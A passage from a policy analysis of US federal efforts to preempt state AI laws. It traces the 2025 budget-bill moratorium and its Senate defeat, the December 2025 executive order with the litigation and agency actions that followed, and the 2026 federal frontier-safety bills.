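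The exceptions were badly drafted. Apart from criminal laws, the House spared only laws that met three conditions, which it joined with "and":

1. The law's main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline procedures such as permits.
2. The law placed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design rule or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
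3. Any fee was reasonable, based on cost, and no different for comparable non-AI systems.

Product liability law could meet the second condition but fails the first, since nobody wrote it to help AI companies. A literal reading of the exception would have protected hardly any generally applicable laws. The drafters can't have wanted that, and a court might still have spared product liability law by deciding that it doesn't "regulate" AI. By the end of June, senators had changed the "and" between the first two conditions to "or".

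The exception for laws with criminal penalties was also odd, because a state could perhaps have kept an AI rule in force by making violations a crime. Companies would have disliked that more than a civil fine.

The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarises the section as a spending measure and mentions the moratorium only in the full text. The House placed no duties on AI developers, so a company whose filing had asked for this clause would have been at level 4 on the five-level scale.

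### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held only 53 seats. Senators cannot filibuster a budget reconciliation bill, so it needs only a simple majority to pass, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Inside Privacy reports that the Senate passed the 2025 budget bill, a reconciliation bill, by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

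Reconciliation is meant only for budget matters. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can object to a provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule, and provisions that do generally need 60 votes to stay in the bill.

The House clause was vulnerable because a ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with buying computers for the Commerce Department. Even Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group that supported the moratorium, thought it unlikely to survive in that form. Senators could improve its chances by making it a condition of a federal grant. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) states that the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A state's promise to accept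 money in exchange for not enforcing its AI laws could meet that test.

The Byrd rule may also help explain why the moratorium came without a federal safety standard. A duty to test frontier models or report serious incidents would have had almost no effect on the budget, so the parliamentarian would probably have advised against that too. According to LawAI, most supporters said Congress would write a federal framework later. LawAI objected that a ban on state regulation would make Congress less likely to do so. This seems right, since companies that already had ten years of preemption would have had little reason to accept federal duties in exchange for it.

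### Senator Cruz's versions

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published his first version of the moratorium provision on 5 June. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that helps states extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) administers the fund.

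Cruz's bill text, which the advocacy group TCAI reproduced in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept more of the House's approach than the title of Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) suggested. One subsection denied broadband money to states that enforced AI laws. The next barred any "eligible entity", meaning here a state or territory, from enforcing such laws for ten years, and didn't limit the ban to those that took the money. Cruz also removed the exception for criminal laws, which made his version stricter than the House's in that respect.

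Cruz then revised the text to satisfy the parliamentarian. Axios (2025) reported on 23 June that the new version called the moratorium a "temporary pause", although it still lasted ten years. The parliamentarian had ruled on 21 June that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive. The text Cruz published on 25 June applied the pause only to states and localities that received BEAD money after the bill became law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, he described it as an "optional $500 million state AI program".

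The main dispute became whether the pause was optional. Cruz's text referred to money from the whole broadband program as well as the new $500 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that if a state accepted some of the new money and then broke the pause, even by accident, the Commerce Department could take back the state's entire share of the $42.45 billion. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new money was only 1.2% of the program.

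Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's claim that the scheme was optional harder to believe by writing that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional scheme could do only if every state joined. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the left-leaning Center for American Progress pointed out this contradiction and cited a Bloomberg report that the parliamentarian had advised Cruz on 26 June to rewrite the provision again.

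The Senate released another version on 27 June. The Center for American Progress thought it addressed nearly all the problems with existing broadband money. Cruz's office said a state could lose its existing money only if it accepted some of the new money and then broke the pause (Neenan, 2025, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*). Cantwell replied that Lutnick could pressure states to accept the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans.

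If Cruz was right, the pause might have done little for frontier developers. Divided evenly, $500 million is $10 million per state, so California could have turned down its share and enforced its frontier safety law against every large developer that did business there. The pause would have helped the companies much more if Lutnick could have made it hard for states to refuse.

Bullock and Arnold argued that companies could also have sued over the pause. Cruz's text barred states from enforcing certain laws but did not give the Commerce Department sole power to punish violations, and courts have let airlines sue states under similar wording. A developer could therefore have used the pause as a defence against a state that had taken the money, even if Commerce officials did not object to the state's actions. They thought this broke the Byrd rule, because a company's right to sue is not a condition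 of a grant to a state.

Some supporters of the moratorium also disliked tying it to the BEAD broadband program. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted a ten-year moratorium, but its *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025) warned that combining two unrelated policies could harm innovation in both areas.

### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

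Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried about how the moratorium would affect state laws that protect musicians and children. On Friday 27 June her office told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that she would try to remove the provision because repeated attempts to reach an agreement with Cruz had failed. Two days later she and Cruz announced a deal.

The compromise text (U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*) shortened the pause to five years and applied it only to states that took some of the new $500 million. It also listed examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, including those on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. However, the exempt laws had to address AI "without undue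 or disproportionate burden".

That phrase drew immediate criticism, and the deal collapsed after about a day. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn's office had confirmed the collapse. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", according to Sentinel Colorado, while Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

Cruz proposed the compromise on the Senate floor as amendment 2602, on Blackburn's behalf, according to LegiPlex's log of the debate. He then withdrew it. Blackburn and Cantwell's own amendment, as published by the U.S. Senate, was a single instruction: "Strike section 40012." Senators agreed to it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, in record vote 363 (Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025)). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the provision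 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The pause that the senators rejected was ten years long, not five as some news reports say, because the five-year compromise was an amendment that never took effect. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, the union federation AFL-CIO also distinguished the amendment's five years from the ten in "the underlying bill".

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests. MeriTalk notes that Cruz voted to remove the provision after championing it for weeks. He later claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Nobody can verify this, but the compromise would have needed only a simple majority. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans did object, some because they thought their states had valuable AI laws and others because they didn't want to put broadband grants at risk.

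The House accepted the Senate's bill on 3 July by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day without any moratorium.

| Version | Length | Who could not enforce AI laws | Money attached | Generally applicable laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | Ten years | All states and localities | $500 million for the Commerce Department's computer systems | Apparently meant to be exempt if they treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way |
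| Cruz, 5 June | Ten years | All states and localities, read literally | $500 million added to BEAD | Apparently meant to be exempt, with common law as an example |
| "Temporary pause", 25 June | Ten years | States and localities that received BEAD money after enactment | $500 million added to BEAD | Exempt |
| Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June | Five years | States and localities that took some of the new money | $500 million added to BEAD | Exempt if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

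### Which laws are "generally applicable"

Cruz assured states that the pause would not affect their "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection. Its reach would have depended largely on which laws courts considered tech-neutral.

A fraud statute is clearly generally applicable. California's SB 53, which became law after the moratorium failed, probably isn't, because its duties fall specifically on AI companies (LawAI). Tennessee's ban on copying a musician's voice is harder to classify, and so are older laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. Privacy laws are probably an example of these older laws, because AI developers collect so much data. LawAI looked for court decisions that would settle which laws are generally applicable and found none that helped much.

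The House's test was whether a law treated AI the same as other systems with "comparable functions". A court can apply this to a hiring tool by comparing it with a paper questionnaire or an older computer program. The test works much less well for a frontier model, since no other kind of software can do most of what it does. Cruz's first version dropped the comparison and gave common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions, as an example of generally applicable law. This was clearer for someone who wanted to sue a developer for negligence.

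The burden test in the compromise caused the sharpest disagreement. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the test probably defeated Blackburn's purpose. Tennessee's voice law affects AI companies almost exclusively, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate, and the compromise would then have failed to protect the law she cared about. They based this partly on a comma that separates the words about burden from the preceding list of laws, which suggests that those words apply to the whole list and not only to its last item, common law.

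The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected this reading. It argued that the compromise only added examples of laws that were already exempt, and that critics were looking for an excuse to stop the pause. Blackburn and Cruz may well have intended only to add examples. But courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and R Street's reading would have left the burden test with almost none. Arnold and Bullock's interpretation therefore seems more likely to have prevailed, though only after much litigation.

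Opponents thought the test would affect private lawsuits as well as state regulators. Cantwell warned that it would affect thousands of pending cases against social media companies, because families and school districts would have to prove that the laws they relied on did not unduly burden the companies (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). The amendment doesn't specify who would have to prove this, so a judge could instead have required the company to show that the burden was undue, which would have been much better for the families.

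### The arguments for and against it

The sponsors mostly made the same argument as the companies. Russ Fulcher, a Republican congressman, said that "a patchwork of various state laws" was bad for innovation, companies and their customers (The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*). Cruz emphasised the power of large states. He wrote in a summary, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), that no state should be able to "set AI rules for the entire country". His committee also published a statement from the American Innovators Network, a start-up group, which said that the cost of complying with many state regimes had become "a complete barrier to entry".

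A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told IAPP that Polis backed the moratorium. Colorado had passed the broadest AI law of any state the year before.

State officials of both parties opposed the moratorium. Senate Commerce Committee (2025) counted 40 attorneys general among the opponents. One of them, Alan Wilson, a South Carolina Republican, said that Congress wanted to "tie our hands" instead of offering its own solutions. More than 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress in opposition, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued in remarks published by The Financial Express that Congress was incapable of meaningful AI regulation but "quite capable of failing to act while also banning states from acting".

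Wiener's objection is a good one, because the sponsors gave no date for Congress to write federal rules, and the moratorium would have stayed in force even if Congress wrote none. A moratorium of one or two years might have given Congress time to work while keeping some pressure on it. Ten years is a very long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was less than three years old when the House voted.

Cruz's concern about a single state setting policy for others is strongest for laws on how companies train frontier models and weaker for many of the other laws the moratorium would have blocked. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 laws that would have been blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). A city's rule about where driverless taxis may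 stop, for example, doesn't set policy for anyone else. LawAI compares the moratorium to stopping states from regulating electricity in its early days, which would have left the federal government to license electricians.

None of those 200 laws dealt with severe risks from frontier models. But the moratorium would have blocked SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law, or at least made them unenforceable in any state subject to it.

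### How far the filings led to the moratorium

The timing suggests a connection between the companies' filings and the moratorium. OpenAI and Google wrote to the White House on 13 March, and the House committee published its draft less than nine weeks later. Michael Kratsios runs the White House science office that received the filings. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that he and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, supported the moratorium. Kratsios may have supported it partly because of the filings, but he could also have reached that view without them.

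The moratorium's wording makes a direct link to the companies' filings less likely. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws on frontier model security as a reward for companies that cooperated with the government. The moratorium covered nearly every law about AI and did not require companies to cooperate. Google's request was also about frontier models, though its reference to laws that "affect" them could be read broadly. The moratorium also covered "automated decision systems", including tools for screening tenants and job applicants, which neither company had asked Congress to protect. If the committee had worked from OpenAI's filing, it would probably have mentioned frontier models.

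Cruz's versions and OpenAI's proposal both made preemption part of a voluntary exchange. But OpenAI wanted to reward companies for working with federal officials, whereas Cruz wanted to pay states for giving up their AI laws. Unlike OpenAI, Cruz proposed an exchange because he needed to satisfy the Byrd rule.

The scope of the moratorium is closer to what business associations and investors wanted in March. The General Catalyst Institute and the Business Roundtable had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws without limiting preemption to frontier models. But both had also asked for a national standard or framework, and the House provided neither.

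The idea of preemption also came from outside the companies. In 2024, Ball and Rozenshtein argued for preempting state laws on AI models, and that December a bipartisan House task force described preemption as an option. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer published their article about 1,000 state AI bills around the time the committee released its draft. They called on Congress "to get serious about preemption" and objected to AI bills in general, so their article fits the moratorium's scope better than OpenAI's filing does. It probably came too late to have inspired the draft, though Frazier and Thierer may have made the same case in private.

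Cruz had suggested a moratorium at a Senate hearing in May, and some prominent technology leaders welcomed it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. That month, Sam Altman complained to Cruz about having to comply with fifty sets of rules.

There is better evidence that companies lobbied for the moratorium once it existed. Bloomberg Government called it "the top priority" for technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Lobbyists for Amazon and Google also supported preemption that year, as did the trade groups CCIA and TechNet. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly in June that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly.

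Published accounts of Microsoft's March filing include no request about state law, yet within four months the moratorium was among the company's main aims in Washington. Amazon's filing apparently contained no such request either. A company's filing was therefore a poor guide to whether it would lobby for preemption once Congress was considering a bill. The companies may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted preemption all along and left it out of their filings.

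Lobbying disclosures don't show whether a company supported the moratorium, because companies don't have to say which side of a bill they took. The budget bill also dealt with taxes, Medicaid and the auction of radio frequencies, so a technology company that listed it might have cared mostly about its taxes.

There seems to be no published evidence that anyone in Congress drafted the moratorium from a filing, or that a company supplied the wording. The filings and the moratorium more likely grew out of the same campaign against state AI laws. The filings may have helped by showing Republicans that leading developers would welcome preemption, but members of Congress could have learned that just as easily from the companies' lobbyists.

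## The AI Action Plan and the December 2025 executive order

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House proposed a way to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 advised agencies to limit funding for states with burdensome AI rules. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that instructed agencies to do so and added plans to sue states and to look for grounds for preemption in existing statutes. By December 2026, the Justice Department had opposed at least two state AI laws in court, but neither was a frontier safety law, and no state appears to have lost funding under the order.

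### The Action Plan on state law

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July, after the consultation that the companies answered in March. Its main passage on state law directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, to work with agencies that have AI-related funding programs. According to the text quoted by IAPP, those agencies should consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" and give less money where the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The plan also calls for the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act of 1934.

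The words about effectiveness are an important limit. If a state banned a certain kind of AI in hospitals, an agency could reasonably refuse to pay for a trial of it there. It would be much harder to explain how a law like SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, could hinder the same trial.

The AI Action Plan was advisory and had no legal force. The three executive orders Trump signed alongside it covered ideological bias in the government's own AI, permits for data centers, and exports, but none covered state AI laws. OpenAI and Google had wanted the administration to support preemption by Congress, but the plan proposed no legislation.

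### Dinesh's comparison with the filings

Dinesh compared the plan with seven companies' March filings and concluded that the companies had won several provisions they wanted. Meta had asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, and the White House promised to explore one. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan included some for data centers.

Dinesh also counts the passage on grants as a match, describing it as "functionally enacting federal preemption of state laws". That description overstates the passage's effect, because a state that loses a grant can still enforce its law.

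According to Dinesh, Amazon explicitly asked for federal preemption of a "patchwork" of state laws, as Google did. This supports the Harvard study's description of Amazon. It would also move Amazon's filing from level 0 to level 4 on the five-level scale, since no account mentions Amazon being willing to accept a binding safety duty. Dinesh also reports that Microsoft complained of regulatory fragmentation, which would be level 1 if Microsoft meant differences between states.

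The White House's plan called for stronger enforcement of export controls, although some companies had sought looser rules. Google called the Biden administration's rules on chip exports too onerous, OpenAI wanted more countries to qualify for the lightest restrictions, and Meta wanted an exemption for open models. Dinesh takes the plan's position as a sign that national security can outweigh the industry's wishes, but the industry was divided, since Anthropic had asked for tighter controls.

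Dinesh argues that the matches can't be coincidental because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider relevant comments. But that duty applies when an agency writes a binding rule, and the plan was an advisory report. Even then, an agency may reject a comment after considering it.

Officials could have reached the same position as the companies without relying on their filings. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, the president's science and AI advisers, had already supported the moratorium, and Senator Cruz had tied state AI laws to federal broadband money. A match is better evidence of influence when the detail is unusual, as with Meta's permit, but the passage on grants doesn't closely resemble anything OpenAI or Google requested. IAPP, which analysed 755 comments from organisations, placed it among the ideas that seemed to come mainly from "the administration's own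 internal guideposts". Drafts of the plan or officials' emails would be much better evidence either way.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House leaders planned to add preemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. They had not released the text when MultiState described the plan, so it is unclear which state laws they wanted to block. MultiState expected a measure narrower than the moratorium, aimed at laws such as SB 53 in Democratic states, to win over Republicans who had objected in the summer.

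Several Republican governors objected anyway. Ron DeSantis of Florida called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech" and said putting it in the defense bill was an "insult to voters". Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also criticised the idea. State leaders complained, as they had in June, that Congress would freeze their powers without offering a federal framework. This time the sponsors could not blame the Byrd rule for the missing framework, because the rule doesn't apply to the defense bill.

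Bullock (2025) wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Congress had passed none of the preemption proposals the White House had backed.

### The executive order and OpenAI's footnote

On 8 December, Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week to preempt state AI laws. *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025), published in the National Law Review the same day, pointed out that OpenAI had already conceded in footnote 5 of its March filing that preemption would take an act of Congress. It predicted that anyone challenging the order in court would cite the footnote.

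The footnote would not have settled such a case, because judges decide for themselves what the Constitution allows, whatever a company has told the White House. The footnote was also consistent with the order Trump later signed on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the Federal Register, which does not claim to preempt any state law. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that until then it would act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

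Most of the order consists of instructions to federal officials:

| Instruction | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Secretary | 11 March 2026 |
| Set AI conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce Secretary, through NTIA | 11 March 2026 |
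| Consider similar conditions on other grants | All agencies | None |
| Start deciding whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that preempts state ones | FCC chairman | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| Explain when federal consumer law preempts state rules on AI outputs | FTC chairman | 11 March 2026 |
| Recommend a preemption law to Congress | White House AI and science advisers | None |

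Bullock warns against taking the order's title at face value. He writes that advocates of preemption had begun to speak of a "federal framework" because voters favor federal AI rules much more than they favor stopping states from making their own.

### Suing the states

The Justice Department could already sue states over laws it considered unconstitutional. The order gave it a dedicated team, the AI Litigation Task Force, to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of AI "dominance". But a court can't strike down a law just because it conflicts with a president's policy, so the department needs some other legal argument in each case. Trump suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and allowed any other argument the Attorney General finds sound.

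The commerce argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally doesn't violate this doctrine unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. Even advocates of the argument usually accept that the AI laws they dislike don't deliberately favour in-state businesses.

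They prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), about an Arizona requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz has argued that proposals like New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to provide substantial safety benefits. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment on which New York's legislators disagreed, and that courts are unlikely to overrule them. The Court in *Pike* also noted that it was not dealing with a safety law.

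Preemption by existing regulations is not much more promising, since few federal rules deal with AI. Bullock adds that if a costly state law did conflict with one, affected companies could sue without the government's help.

The department's first case relied on neither argument. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to guard against biased results. Later that month, the Justice Department (2026) announced it was seeking to join the suit. It argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI's own claims covered equal protection, free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness,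 according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The court did not rule on these arguments. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because legislators might change the law before it took effect (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended all deadlines until it rules on a request from xAI to block the law. xAI can make that request up to 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for carrying out the law or any replacement.

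Colorado then repealed the original rules and passed a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The suit may have encouraged legislators to act, but it was probably not the main cause. Legislators had already postponed the original rules, Governor Polis had criticised them, and MultiState had predicted the previous November that the legislature would scale them back.

In August, the department supported xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views.

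In November 2026, the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force that includes the team that sues states and will also lead AI prosecutions, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The change could give the team more resources or leave it competing with criminal cases for attention.

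### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list would identify state laws for the Justice Department to challenge and determine which states could lose broadband money, and its publication would start the FCC's 90-day deadline. The list itself would not invalidate any state law. Trump required the department to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

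Commerce missed the March deadline. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that neither the list nor the broadband conditions had appeared. Commerce does not appear to have published the list since.

About $21 billion is at stake, left over from the $42.45 billion broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in June 2025. It is called non-deployment money because states planned to spend it on things other than building networks. Trump's order threatens the leftover money of any state whose AI laws Commerce lists, though only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Cruz's final version affected only states that accepted new money.

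It is uncertain how much the law allows. Congress gave the states this money under a formula and did not authorise Commerce to withhold it over unrelated policies. Trump argued that the policies were related because a patchwork of AI laws could undermine broadband projects. Bullock finds this implausible, since a transparency rule for AI companies would hardly affect anyone laying cable.

States had won a similar case shortly before Trump signed the order. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department had unlawfully required states to help enforce immigration law in order to receive its grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending conditions.

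A challenge over broadband money would be harder. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions about the program from the usual rule against arbitrary action, and told courts to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid this limit by arguing that NTIA had no authority to impose the condition, though courts seldom accept such arguments.

Trump also told agencies to consider attaching AI conditions to their other discretionary grants, which Bullock estimates make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion in annual federal grants to state and local governments. An agency could refuse a grant to a state with a disfavoured AI law unless the state agreed not to enforce that law while it received the money. Unlike the Action Plan, the order covers state laws even if they do not interfere with the grant's purpose, so these conditions may be harder to defend in court.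 The outcome would depend largely on how much discretion Congress gave each agency.

The threat to withhold broadband funds could influence states even if courts eventually rejected it, because a state might wait years for its money. It would probably work best on small, rural, Republican-led states, which need the money more and have less reason to fight the administration. California and New York can more easily do without it, and they have the laws that matter most to frontier developers.

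So far the threat has had little visible effect on funding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February 2026 that states would keep the leftover money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, which added that it was still unclear how his department would enforce the AI condition. In March, NTIA postponed its guidance to review comments (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)).

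In September, NTIA decided to spend some of the money on homes and businesses that still lacked internet service. It will not issue guidance on other uses until it knows roughly what this will cost. Under the timetable in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), the process could last into mid-2027. The delay affects states with no AI laws as much as it affects California.

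### What the FCC and FTC can do

The instruction to the FCC is the only one in the order that could lead directly to a binding federal duty for frontier developers. If the FCC required them to report facts about their models, it could try to use that requirement to preempt the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. How much oversight remained would depend on what the FCC made them report, which Trump did not specify.

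But the FCC probably has no power to adopt such a standard. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. The FCC has never claimed significant authority over AI development, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to find new powers in old statutes. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, concluded that using the Act this way would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FCC's deadline also depends on the Commerce list, so the countdown to it doesn't seem to have begun.

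In July 2026, nearly four months late, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the commission argued that users expect a model to aim for accurate answers. On this theory, a company that quietly alters accurate answers to satisfy a state discrimination law deceives its users. The FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, so the FTC relied on conflict preemption, with Colorado's replacement law as its main example.

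A policy statement generally can't preempt state law by itself, though companies could cite it in court. Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used its power over deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

The theory also has a weakness that the FTC partly acknowledged. A company that clearly tells users how it has adjusted its model is not deceiving them, so it could comply with both the state law and the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC wanted such disclosures to be prominent and persistent, and might still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one. In its comments on the proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) objected that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the First Amendment bars the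 FTC from deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough.

Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect frontier safety laws. SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it manages severe risks, but it doesn't require the developer to change a model's truthful answers.

### The recommendation to Congress

Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. They were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. The order did not list frontier safety as an exception, but it let them add others.

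These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. The Justice Department may still sue over a child safety law, and agencies may try to withhold grants because of one. Some right-leaning commentators expected officials to leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock thought such a policy might be unworkable or unappealing to the White House, because legislators could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety measures.

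The White House released its four-page recommendation in March 2026. The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and expected Republicans to have trouble fitting all of it into one bill that could win bipartisan support.

White House officials also intervened directly in Republican-led states to change AI bills they disliked, according to Axios. Such pressure requires no legal authority and may have influenced legislation more than the parts of the order that agencies had yet to carry out. But states kept passing AI laws. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were considering what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe, while Congress had stalled.

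### Whether frontier safety laws were targets

The White House originally meant to single out SB 53. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as "purely speculative". The draft also blamed such laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that some of their supporters were using fear to shape regulation for their own benefit. The version Trump signed criticised only Colorado's law by name. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

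Bullock considered New York's RAISE Act a likely target too, but the federal government does not appear to have sued over either law. The two state laws it is known to have opposed in court deal with discrimination and fake nude images.

Bullock describes SB 53 as a light transparency law that requires safety protocols of a kind every frontier developer already publishes, so it would be hard to convince a judge that the law places an excessive burden on commerce. The administration may also have become less eager to challenge it. The Action Plan treated severe AI risks as a serious matter, and by July 2026 the administration had itself restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models.

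The disclosure duties in these laws may still be vulnerable under the First Amendment. xAI has separately challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and Jenner & Block reports that the case has reached a federal appeals court. A broad ruling for xAI could help a developer challenge SB 53. It could also give Commerce a reason to put SB 53 on its list, since the order requires the department to include laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

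## Federal bills of 2026 that join preemption to safety duties

In 2026, members of Congress began writing bills that would replace state frontier safety laws with federal duties, which neither the moratorium nor the executive order would have done. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft in June and introduced a revised bill in July. Senators were negotiating their own version in September, and House plans from November would keep stronger state laws in force. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. By then OpenAI and Google, which had offered only voluntary cooperation in 2025, had proposed binding federal duties.

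### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June with two other members from each party. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The first title contains the frontier rules, but most of the 269 pages deal with other subjects, such as job statistics, AI lessons in schools and research security.

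The rules cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. A company that trained such a model would be a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, and a "large" frontier developer if they had more than $500 million. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), advised that most companies using AI would not have to comply with these rules.

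All frontier developers would have two main duties:

- They would publish a report on each new model, no later than its release, with the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk.
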